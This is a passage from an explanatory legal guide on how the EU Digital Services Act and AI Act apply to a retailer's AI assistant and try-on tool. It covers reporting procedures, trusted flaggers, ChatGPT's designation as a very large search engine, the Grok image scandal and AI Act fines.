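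The effect of a block also depends on what the customer sees next. A customer who gets only an error message may feel accused, while one who sees the garment on a computer-generated model instead has lost a few seconds. If the retailer offers that alternative, it can set a stricter threshold for pictures than for chat. An employee should still review a sample of blocked requests each week, with customers' names removed, because wrong blocks are otherwise easy to miss.

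## Must the company take reports of illegal output and use trusted flaggers?

No EU law gives the provider of an ordinary chatbot a general duty to take reports about its answers, though customers or victims are often the first to notice abuse that even a good filter misses. The Digital Services Act (DSA) procedure for reporting illegal content covers material that users supply, which probably excludes a chatbot's answers. The AI Act requires the retailer to correct reported misuse of its try-on function, but only for abusive sexual images. Trusted flaggers matter only if the retailer also runs an online platform.

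### Hosts and online platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates intermediaries, which are services that carry or store other people's information. A hosting service, such as cloud storage, stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public at the user's request.

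Article 16, on notice and action, applies to every host, however small. The trusted-flagger rules in Article 22 apply only to online platforms, and Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises (roughly, those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets) from them unless they run a very large online platform.

The retailer becomes a host as soon as customers can post reviews on its website, whether or not it uses AI. It probably doesn't become an online platform, because recital 13 excludes services where publishing users' material is only a minor, ancillary feature that can't work without the main service. The recital's example is the comments section of an online newspaper, and a shop's product reviews are very similar.

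### Notice and action

Suppose a customer makes a nude picture of a colleague with some AI tool and attaches it to a coat review on the retailer's website. The colleague, who has never shopped there, can report it, because Article 16 opens the procedure to any person or organisation. The retailer must provide an electronic form or address that is easy to find and use, and that helps people to include:

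- why they consider the content illegal;
- its exact location, such as the web address;
- their name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that they believe in good faith that the report is accurate and complete.

The retailer must confirm receipt of the report without undue delay if the colleague has left contact details. It must then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the colleague what it decided and how to challenge the decision. If the retailer used software to process or decide on the report, it must say so.

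If the retailer removes the picture, Article 17 requires it to give the customer who posted it a statement of reasons, if it has their contact details. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also promptly inform the police or judicial authorities.

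*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, points out that the procedure covers only illegal content. That category is broad, and the examples in recital 12 include hate speech, child sexual abuse images, private images shared without consent, counterfeit goods and breaches of consumer law. A customer who merely got bad advice about sizes has no grounds for a notice under Article 16.

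As worded, Article 16 requires a host to decide what to do about a report, but doesn't require it to remove the material. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements*, a legal article on the provision, examines what "action" it requires and how it relates to older takedown duties. The pressure to remove content comes mainly from Article 6, which protects a host from liability for users' material as long as the host doesn't actually know the material is illegal. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access.

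A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The colleague's report would very likely meet that test, but a rival's claim that a coat in a customer's photograph infringes a registered design might not. A host's general awareness that people sometimes post illegal pictures on its site does not count as knowledge. If the retailer loses the protection, other EU or national law decides whether it is liable.

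### Trusted flaggers

To become a trusted flagger, an organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that oversees the DSA in the country where the organisation is established. It must show that it has expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, is independent of all online platforms, and reports diligently, accurately and objectively. Industry bodies can qualify, so a fashion association could in principle report counterfeit coats as a trusted flagger.

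By May 2026, national authorities had appointed more than 70 trusted flaggers, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). They include the Bank of Ireland for financial scams, Someturva for online harassment such as sharing intimate images without consent, and Child Focus for child abuse material.

Trusted flaggers use the same reporting procedure as everyone else, but a platform must give their notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, though Article 22 sets no deadline in hours or days. The priority applies only to notices within the flagger's area of expertise, so a report from the Bank of Ireland about a nude picture would have no special status. The platform must still check for itself whether the content is illegal.

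Each trusted flagger must publish a report at least once a year on its notices and what the hosts did about them. A platform that receives many inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger can alert the national authority, which can suspend or revoke the flagger's status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) cover how flaggers are appointed and suspended, and what priority means in technical terms. The Commission planned to adopt the final version in the second half of 2026.

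### Does a chatbot host its answers?

The argument against is that a host stores information provided by a user, whereas a chatbot produces its answers itself. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, argue that users request information through their prompts but can hardly be said to provide it. They add that the Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that even a service that stores users' content can lose its protection by actively promoting it. Writing the content is even further from neutral storage than promoting it.

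The first argument is stronger than the second. Recital 18 of the DSA treats neutrality as a condition for the exemption from liability, not as part of the definition of hosting. A service could therefore lose the exemption for some of its content and still have to provide a reporting procedure. But the definition does require that a user provided the information, and it is hard to say that of a paragraph the model has just generated.

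In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) accept that ChatGPT doesn't host its outputs but argue that it hosts prompts. They reason that the user writes the prompt and implicitly asks for it to be stored by using a service that saves conversations and lets people continue them. They find support in recital 14, which requires a "direct request" for making information public. The definition of hosting doesn't use that phrase for storage, so an indirect request may be enough.

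This argument is strongest for services where people return to old chats. It is weaker for copies that a company keeps to train later models, because the company stores those for its own purposes. If a conversation with the retailer's assistant is deleted when the customer closes the window, very little is left to host.

Even if the argument succeeds, the reporting procedure for private chats would cover the customer's question, which almost nobody else can see, but not the illegal answer, which is what people would want to report. If the retailer hosts its customers' messages, Article 18 also requires it to inform the authorities when an employee reads a credible threat to kill somebody.

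The try-on function is harder to classify because its output is partly the customer's own photograph. If the customer can save the picture in an account, the retailer stores it at the customer's request. One could compare this to an online photo editor, which surely hosts the files that people edit and save there. But the retailer's model generated much of the picture. Recital 29 leaves such questions to a case-by-case assessment of what the service technically does, and a court could go either way. The retailer would be wise to treat saved pictures as hosted, since a reporting form costs little.

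The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 doesn't resolve this. The designation rests on the search function, and *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it leaves the status of the plain chat function open.

### When users publish the output

The classification is much easier once a user publishes something. A customer who posts a generated picture has provided it to the service that displays it, no matter how the picture was made.

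| What happens | Who hosts it? | Is the host an online platform? |
|---|---|---|
| A user shares a chat through a link | The chatbot's provider, at least for the user's part | Probably not, if people need the link to find it |
| Users publish generated images in a public gallery | The gallery's provider | Yes, unless the gallery is a minor, ancillary feature |
| Users publish custom bots that anyone can find | The provider, for the users' instructions and files | Yes |
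| A user posts AI output on a social network | The network, not the chatbot's provider | Yes |
| A company publishes images it generated itself | Nobody, because it is the company's own content | No |

Lorente and Gardhouse do not think shared links are enough to make ChatGPT a platform, because it has no public directory of shared conversations. Adding one would be a small technical step. They note that Meta has started to let people share chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably brings its chatbot within the definition of a platform.

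They regard custom versions of ChatGPT as the clearest case. A paying user writes instructions, uploads files and expects OpenAI to store them until the user deletes them. Any registered user can then find and use the published bot, and the DSA counts this as public because registration is automatic. If someone publishes a bot instructed to write racist abuse, the provider can remove it, which is what Article 16 was designed for. The procedure does not cover abuse the bot has already written in private chats.

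Someone who finds an illegal AI-generated picture on a social network can report it there, and the network has to decide whether to remove it. The DSA doesn't require the network to tell the company whose model made the picture, so the same prompt may produce another one.

### The proposal of Hacker, Engel and Mauer

In early 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed to close this gap by extending the core of the DSA to large generative models. They thought the DSA was out of date when it was adopted, because its drafters had human users of social networks in mind. It didn't cover the models, and its stricter rules for platforms left out closed groups on messaging services, where generated abuse and disinformation can spread. National laws on speech apply to AI output, but they vary widely and mostly lack a quick procedure for complaints. For example, a German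 court had refused to enforce a Polish judgment on speech because it conflicted with German free-speech principles.

They distinguish four kinds of actor:

- the developer, which creates and trains the model;
- the deployer, which fine-tunes it for a particular use;
- the user, professional or private, who generates output and puts it to use;
- the recipient, who only sees the result.

"Deployer" means something different here than in the AI Act. The retailer would be a deployer because it has fine-tuned its assistant, and a professional user when it generates pictures for an advertisement. A customer who types a question is a private user, and someone who sees the advertisement is a recipient.

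The proposal has three layers of duties. First, all large generative models would have to meet minimum standards. Developers and deployers would report their models' performance and their responses to incidents of harmful content, developers would check training data for bias, and professional users would disclose AI-generated material that they publish. Second, the full high-risk rules would apply only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose, because a developer can't analyse every possible use in advance. Third, companies along the chain would have to cooperate, with confidentiality agreements and court orders to protect trade secrets. They could divide the duties by contract, but would have to disclose the main terms so that an injured person would know whom to approach.

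The minimum standards include reporting of harmful output. Any user could flag a problem. Registered trusted flaggers could be private individuals, technically skilled non-profits or volunteer programmers. They would also look for problems by trying different prompts and searching the internet for ways around the safeguards. They would send the prompt and the output to a contact point, which would forward them to the developer, the deployer or both. Engineers would have to respond, handling trusted flaggers' notices first.

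Hacker and colleagues take the term "trusted flagger" from the DSA, but their flaggers would prompt the model to produce illegal material, as adversarial testers do, as well as finding material that already exists, as flaggers do under Article 22 of the DSA. They also want people to report "problematic" output, including misinformation, which is often legal. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because it would give flaggers influence over lawful speech. Limiting reports to illegal output would avoid most of this objection.

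They suggested amending either the DSA or the AI Act's article on users' duties, and thought amending the AI Act was more realistic at the time. The legislature adopted neither amendment.

### What "action" could mean for a model

A social network can remove a post by deleting it, but if a chatbot's provider deletes a saved conversation, the model may still give the next person the same answer. Hacker and colleagues therefore define acting on a report as changing the system or blocking its output so that the reported prompt no longer produces the problem, and looking for easy workarounds.

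| Action | Who can take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored chat or picture | Retailer | The model can produce it again |
| Block the exact prompt | Retailer | A user can change a few words |
| Adjust the instructions or a filter | Retailer | May also block innocent requests |
| Retrain the model to refuse | Mainly the developer | Slow, and can change other behaviour |
| Suspend the account | Retailer | The user can open another |

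Even checking that a repair works is harder than checking that a post is gone. If a prompt used to produce an illegal picture in 3% of attempts, one harmless result after the repair is almost no evidence that it worked. As with the tests before launch, an employee needs about 100 harmless results in a row to be reasonably sure that the failure rate has fallen. The employee should also try rewording the prompt, because otherwise the test will show only that the retailer has blocked the original wording.

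A repair also affects more people than a deletion does. Removing a post silences one author, who receives reasons and can object, while a stricter filter blocks an unknown number of future customers who never hear about the original report. The DSA's statement of reasons therefore has no obvious recipient. If a company acted on reports automatically, a wrong or malicious one could do lasting damage. For instance, somebody might report accurate but embarrassing statements about themselves to stop the chatbot from repeating them.

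*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) calls this kind of rule "notice-and-respond". It compares the rule with the copyright system, in which a service avoids liability by responding to notices, and warns that this system would probably suffer "transplant rejection" if applied to generative AI. The objection is strongest against a rule that demands removal, because there may be nothing to remove. It would not rule out a duty to investigate and make a reasonable repair. Unlike cleaning the training data, reports also reveal failures that nobody foresaw.

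*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) considers the DSA a better model than the AI Act for regulating generative AI as a medium, because the DSA was written for online media. That is a good argument for borrowing the DSA's procedures, but it doesn't bring generated answers within the current definition of hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse see less of a gap, since they find the more important risks in prompts and custom bots. But they too leave private chatbot answers outside the definition, so the gap that Hacker and colleagues described remains, though it is smaller than they thought.

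### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act has no general notice-and-action procedure and no trusted flaggers. Its closest provision is the duty to correct reported misuse under the new bans on abusive sexual images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions notice and action only in a recital, as one possible safeguard.

In one respect, this duty is closer to the 2023 proposal than to the DSA, because it requires the provider to correct the misuse whether or not any copy of the picture remains. Correcting it will often mean changing the system. But the duty covers only two kinds of material, and it gives the person who reports the misuse no procedural rights. If the colleague complains that somebody used the retailer's try-on function to undress her in a picture, the AI Act doesn't require the retailer to confirm receipt, explain its decision or offer an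 appeal.

She can rely on data protection law instead. Her photograph is personal data, so she can ask the retailer to erase the upload and the generated picture, and the retailer must normally respond within a month. If the customer has posted the picture on a social network, she also has to send that network a notice under the DSA. She may therefore face three procedures for one incident, none of which covers all of it.

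### Filtering and the bar on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. At first sight, this conflicts with a ban that practically forces the retailer to check every try-on picture.

Voluntary filtering raises no such problem, because Article 8 only limits what the law and the authorities can demand of a company. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith and with care. That care includes using technology reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible (recital 26). But if the retailer's filter finds an illegal picture in a review and an employee confirms that it's illegal, the retailer knows about it and has to act.

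It is harder to say whether Article 8 of the DSA rules out filtering that the AI Act makes necessary. The AI Act leaves the DSA's liability chapter, which contains Article 8, unaffected. But Article 8 covers only information that an intermediary transmits or stores for others. When the retailer checks a picture its own model has just made, it is inspecting its own product. If generated output falls outside the definition of hosting, it also falls outside the protection of Article 8.

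But if the retailer stores customers' uploads, an authority that ordered it to scan every stored photograph for anything illegal would probably breach Article 8. The bans don't require such scanning, because the retailer can choose other safeguards, such as checking only the finished pictures. Authorities can therefore avoid a conflict between the bans and Article 8 by not interpreting "reasonable and adequate" as requiring a particular scanning method.

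### What the retailer must do, and what it may do

The retailer must offer the full Article 16 procedure for its customer reviews. As an intermediary, it must also give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, so the chat assistant can't handle all of their messages. For the try-on function, it needs a working way to act on reports of abusive sexual images.

The company needs no procedure for other answers from its chat assistant, and it doesn't have to give trusted flaggers priority. That would change if it opened a public gallery where customers post their try-on pictures, the gallery became more than a minor feature, and the company was too large for the small-business exemption.

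The simplest course is to offer one reporting form for everything, since a victim can hardly be expected to know which law applies. The form should work without a customer account, because the person in an abusive picture may not have one. Generated output has no web address, so the retailer could show a short reference number with each answer or picture and use it to find the request. People could then report a suspected image of child abuse without sending a copy, since sending one might itself be a crime. The retailer would have to keep its records long enough for this to work, but no longer than data protection law allows.

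The retailer could also set its own deadlines, such as one day for intimate images and a week for everything else, and give organisations such as Someturva a direct address. An employee should check each report before anyone changes a filter, then test the repair with the reported prompt and several variations. If the fault lies in the model, the retailer should send the prompt and output to the developer, which may be able to fix the fault for every other shop that uses the model.

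## What is added for very large platforms and search engines?

The DSA has extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must look for serious risks their services create for society, reduce those risks and pay for an outside audit. A very large service with AI built into it can hardly comply without testing the AI, and may well have to filter its output, though no article prescribes a particular filter.

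### How a service enters the top tier

Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. Once the figure reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate the service as a very large online platform or search engine. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

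Under Article 34, the company must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design of its service, from related systems such as its algorithms, and from the way people use the service. It must do this every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Even a simple recommendation algorithm can create a "systemic risk" in this sense if enough people use it, whereas in the AI Act the risk must come from an advanced model.

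The DSA groups these risks into four categories. The examples in the table follow Lorente and Gardhouse, who compare social networks with ChatGPT.

| Risk | On a social network | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Shares and recommendations spread illegal posts | A user gets round the safeguards and obtains instructions for fraud |
| Fundamental rights | Ranking reinforces stereotypes | Answers repeat social bias in a confident, neutral tone |
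| Elections, public debate and security | Sensational posts crowd out accurate ones | One smooth answer replaces several sources that people might have compared |
| Health, minors, well-being and gender-based violence | Addictive feeds and harassment | Wrong medical advice, or replies that feed a user's delusions |

These duties apply no matter who produced the content, so a company's risk assessment must cover harmful answers even when its own model wrote them.

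### From mitigation to filters

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article's examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, handling reports faster and marking deepfakes. The company may choose other measures if they work.

Suppose a very large search chatbot sends people to fake clothes shops in 2% of searches for cheap coats. The DSA lets its provider choose a remedy, such as blocking known scam sites, retraining the model or checking every link before showing it. But the provider will only discover the problem by testing, and it must test again to show that the remedy works.

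In recent cases, the Commission has been specific about these general duties. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did too little against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It found that Meta had not properly assessed known tactics, such as AI-generated content that impersonates public figures, and lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, making it easier to report many scams at once, and taking "proactive and reactive measures" to detect them. On services of that size, proactive detection almost certainly means automated filters.

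Meta can still reply, so the finding isn't final. TikTok can also still reply to the preliminary finding in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendation algorithm.

### Auditors and researchers

Under Article 37, the company must pay independent auditors to check its compliance at least once a year. If their opinion isn't fully positive, they recommend measures, and the company has a month to report how it will carry them out or to justify why it won't.

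Article 40 also lets outside researchers vetted by a national authority request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether the company's measures work. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is publicly accessible on the service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar requests to OpenAI. They have no comparable right to data from the retailer's assistant or most other chatbots.

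### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first generative AI service in the top tier. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March. The figure had been 120.4 million half a year earlier. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, which is more than four times the threshold.

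The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. In the statement that Pinsent Masons quotes, the Commission says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers questions "including by searching the web". Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this view by describing a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer.

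Before the designation, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's three main types of intermediary, which transmit information, store it temporarily or host it (Tech Policy Press, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). The problem predates ChatGPT, because the DSA classes search engines as intermediaries without specifying which type they are. The Commission's full reasoning might help, but the Commission had not published the decision as of September, according to the compliance guide by the company Kaamel.

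The alternative was to designate ChatGPT as a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's material, and could have given OpenAI a host's protection from liability. But it's doubtful that the designation would have extended that protection to text from OpenAI's own model.

The Commission also considers whether a chatbot is part of another service. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source compares ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source adds that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

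### Do the duties cover the whole chatbot?

The most important open question about the designation is which conversations it covers. Stan, citing Politico, reports that it may leave most of them uncovered. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA's extra duties should apply to the answer, but they may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for.

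Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. They also think the chat function could be included, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems". Even if it isn't, they argue that OpenAI has to consider how the design of its model affects the information people receive.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search the web, since it was trained on much of the internet and people use it for the same purpose. This stretches the definition a long way, because a model that answers from memory isn't searching all websites, even in principle.

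The argument from related systems is better. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that ChatGPT may determine automatically whether to search. A conversation can therefore move in and out of the search function without the user choosing it. Because the same model also writes the other answers, OpenAI could hardly assess how it selects and summarises sources without examining that model.

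The argument weakens as a conversation moves away from looking things up. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT every night about wanting to disappear, and ChatGPT never searches the web. Article 34 covers risks to minors and to mental well-being, but on a narrow reading OpenAI could leave these conversations out of its risk assessment.

### What OpenAI has done so far

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Until then, only the DSA's general duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that both the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024.

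An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the new requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so. Shortly before its designation, OpenAI announced that companies could advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will also have to include its advertising in the assessment and publish a searchable collection of the ads.

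Designating ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't impose the duties to provide notice and action or to give priority to trusted flaggers. ChatGPT has these duties only to the extent that it is also a host or an online platform, for example for the custom bots that users publish. The Irish Times also lists removing illegal content among the new obligations of all three services, which is therefore misleading for ChatGPT. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that every search engine is a host, notice and action would apply more widely, but the DSA doesn't settle this.

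Risk mitigation could lead to a similar result. Article 35 lists better handling of notices and cooperation with trusted flaggers as examples of mitigation measures, so the Commission might find OpenAI's measures inadequate if people had no good way to report illegal answers. It would be enforcing Article 35, though, not the reporting rules, and people who report an answer wouldn't gain the procedural rights that hosts must give them.

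OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16. Its transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom bots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, and includes notices from trusted flaggers. The report also covers internal complaints and out-of-court disputes, which the DSA regulates only for online platforms. So OpenAI seems to accept that at least some of its services are online platforms, but this doesn't mean it regards ChatGPT's ordinary answers as hosted content.

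### Grok's pictures on X

X, the social network that Grok is built into, is a very large online platform. In late December 2025, X introduced a function that let people edit pictures by typing instructions to Grok. Users uploaded or selected photographs of real women and children and had Grok undress them or put them in sexual poses, and the pictures spread on X.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that at least 23,000 of the images Grok posted were child sexual abuse images. The figure is an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, which examined a sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures Grok posted over eleven days. Scaling up the results, the group estimated that about 3 million pictures were sexualised and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

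The sample must therefore have contained about 100 such pictures of children:

100 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million = 23,000

With so few, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. The group's category of sexualised pictures was also wider than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even the lower figure is about 1,700 pictures a day.

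On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended its December 2023 investigation to cover more of X's recommendation algorithms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) connects the Grok case to Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

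The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission will check whether X carried out a targeted risk assessment before the launch and submitted it. Seck and Maier think the large number of images makes it more than likely that X made no assessment in good faith. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the images don't prove it, because X could have assessed the risk and badly underestimated it. Even then, X might have broken Article 35, which requires effective measures.

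The investigation appears to still be open after more than ten months. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats it as a test of whether Europe needs more AI law or should enforce what it has. The case is still needed despite the ban that the EU adopted after the scandal, because the ban can't cover what X did a year before it took effect.

The DSA can also cover pictures that the ban usually doesn't, such as Grok's many pictures of women in bikinis. X must assess and reduce the risk of gender-based violence on its service, and thousands of such pictures made without the women's consent could well add to that risk. But Seck and Maier point out that the DSA doesn't cover undressing apps that aren't part of a platform or search engine. The ban covers those apps however few users they have.

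### How the DSA and the AI Act fit together

An AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine has to comply with both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment calls the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Before a very large social network adds a picture editor, the DSA requires it to assess whether people will use the editor to digitally undress others, and to choose safeguards. Its auditors later check whether it did this properly. The Commission officials who enforce the DSA can ask the AI Office whether the editor falls under one of the AI Act's bans. If the safeguards do not work, the AI Office can open its own case.

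Complying well with the DSA should help the network comply with the ban, since it would already have evidence that its safeguards work. But it wouldn't guarantee compliance, because the ban covers what the editor can produce, even if nobody publishes it. The DSA concerns risks across the whole service, so the network might reduce them by stopping abusive pictures from spreading while the editor can still produce them.

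Under recital 118 of the original AI Act, a company whose model is part of a designated service should normally be presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The newer recital has no such presumption for systems. It also doesn't specify how long the AI Office should wait for the DSA assessment, or whether it has to wait if the harm is obvious. Neither recital is binding, so the AI Office could probably act immediately in an urgent case.

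Recital 32 also restricts how officials share evidence. They may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose X gave the Commission internal test results in the Grok investigation. Without X's agreement, the AI Office couldn't use them to show a breach of the ban and would have to request them again under its own powers. The restriction protects companies from having evidence they supply in one case used in another, but it could slow down cases in which both laws apply. It should matter less for the risk assessment reports that the DSA requires companies to publish.

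The authorities must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Recital 32 applies to an AI system that "qualifies as" a very large search engine or is embedded in one. If only the search function qualifies, the DSA assessment may be the first step for some of ChatGPT's answers and irrelevant to others, even within one conversation.

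### Why almost none of this reaches the retailer

Zalando, a clothing retailer, is in the top tier because it also lets other sellers offer goods on its website and has enough users. The retailer in the example sells only its own stock and is probably not an online platform, even with its customer reviews. If it is neither a platform nor a search engine, it can't enter the top tier, even with 45 million customers a month.

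A retailer's assistant that runs on an OpenAI model through the API is still the retailer's own service, not part of ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to include the retailer's returns policy in its risk assessment, and the retailer doesn't have to commission an audit.

The retailer will mostly notice the rules as a customer of larger services. If it advertises on Instagram, it may have to prove its identity because Meta has tightened its checks. If OpenAI makes a model safer to comply with the DSA, the API version may become safer too, although OpenAI doesn't have to make the same changes there. If a very large social network built the retailer's try-on function into its own app, the network would have to assess the function's risks and would probably ask the retailer for its test results before launching it.

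## Who enforces these duties, and who pays for harm?

National authorities enforce the AI Act against the retailer, while the AI Office supervises the developer of the model the retailer uses. People harmed by the retailer's product receive nothing from fines under the Act. They have to claim compensation under other laws, including data protection law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

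### Who supervises whom

The AI Office is solely responsible for the rules on general-purpose models. Article 75, as amended in July 2026, also makes the Office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same undertaking (roughly, corporate group) as the developer. It also gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

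National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everyone else. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Company | Role | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the retailer's model | Provider of the model | AI Office |
| Retailer with its own assistant | Provider and deployer of the system | National authority |
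| Company that sells a chatbot built on its own model | Provider of both | AI Office |
| Retailer whose staff use that chatbot | Deployer | National authority |

The last two rows show that one product can have two supervisors. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. The AI Office therefore deals with the matter if the chatbot the retailer bought doesn't mark its pictures, but the national authority does if the retailer uses those pictures in misleading advertisements without a label.

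National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in products regulated under Annex I, AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. If a bank built a credit-scoring tool on its own model, for example, its financial supervisor would normally oversee the tool.

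The AI Office would take over supervision of the retailer if the retailer trained its own model, and probably also if its fine-tuning crossed the one-third threshold and made it the provider of a new model. The retailer would also answer to the AI Office for a try-on function that it supplied to a very large social network.

A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can't open its own case under the Act. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

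### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets three levels of fines for companies that offer or use AI systems, and each is a maximum, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* notes. Each maximum is normally the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The fixed amount is higher for any company with less than 500 million euros in turnover, so the percentages matter mostly to large companies.

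For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two ceilings applies. The 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps, except for breaches of the bans. Small mid-caps are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 staff and either at most 150 million euros in turnover or at most 129 million euros in assets.

With a turnover of 200 million euros, the retailer could still be a small mid-cap if it had 500 staff and 100 million euros in assets.

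| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Retailer, ordinary rule | Retailer as small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €35 million |
| Article 50, or most duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €6 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €2 million |

As a small mid-cap with a turnover of 200 million euros, the retailer could therefore be fined at most 3%, or 6 million euros, for a missing AI notice. A small shop with a turnover of 5 million could be fined at most 150,000 euros for the same breach, and 350,000 for breaking a ban. Actual fines should usually be much lower, since authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated.

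Article 99 leaves out some duties, including AI literacy and the fundamental rights impact assessment. The penalty for breaching these depends on national law if the company is under national supervision. The amendment lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises up to the middle ceiling for breaching any applicable provision. A chatbot company that trains its own model could therefore face a much larger fine for neglecting AI literacy than the retailer would in some countries.

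Article 101 sets the fines for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The article sets no lower maximum for small companies. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. This could be worse for the retailer than being fined itself, because its assistant would stop working until it switched to another model.

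### Commitments and daily penalties

The AI Office can ask companies for information, inspect their premises and order access to their systems. If it then suspects that a system breaks the rules, it can open a formal investigation. Before deciding against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it thinks the company should do.

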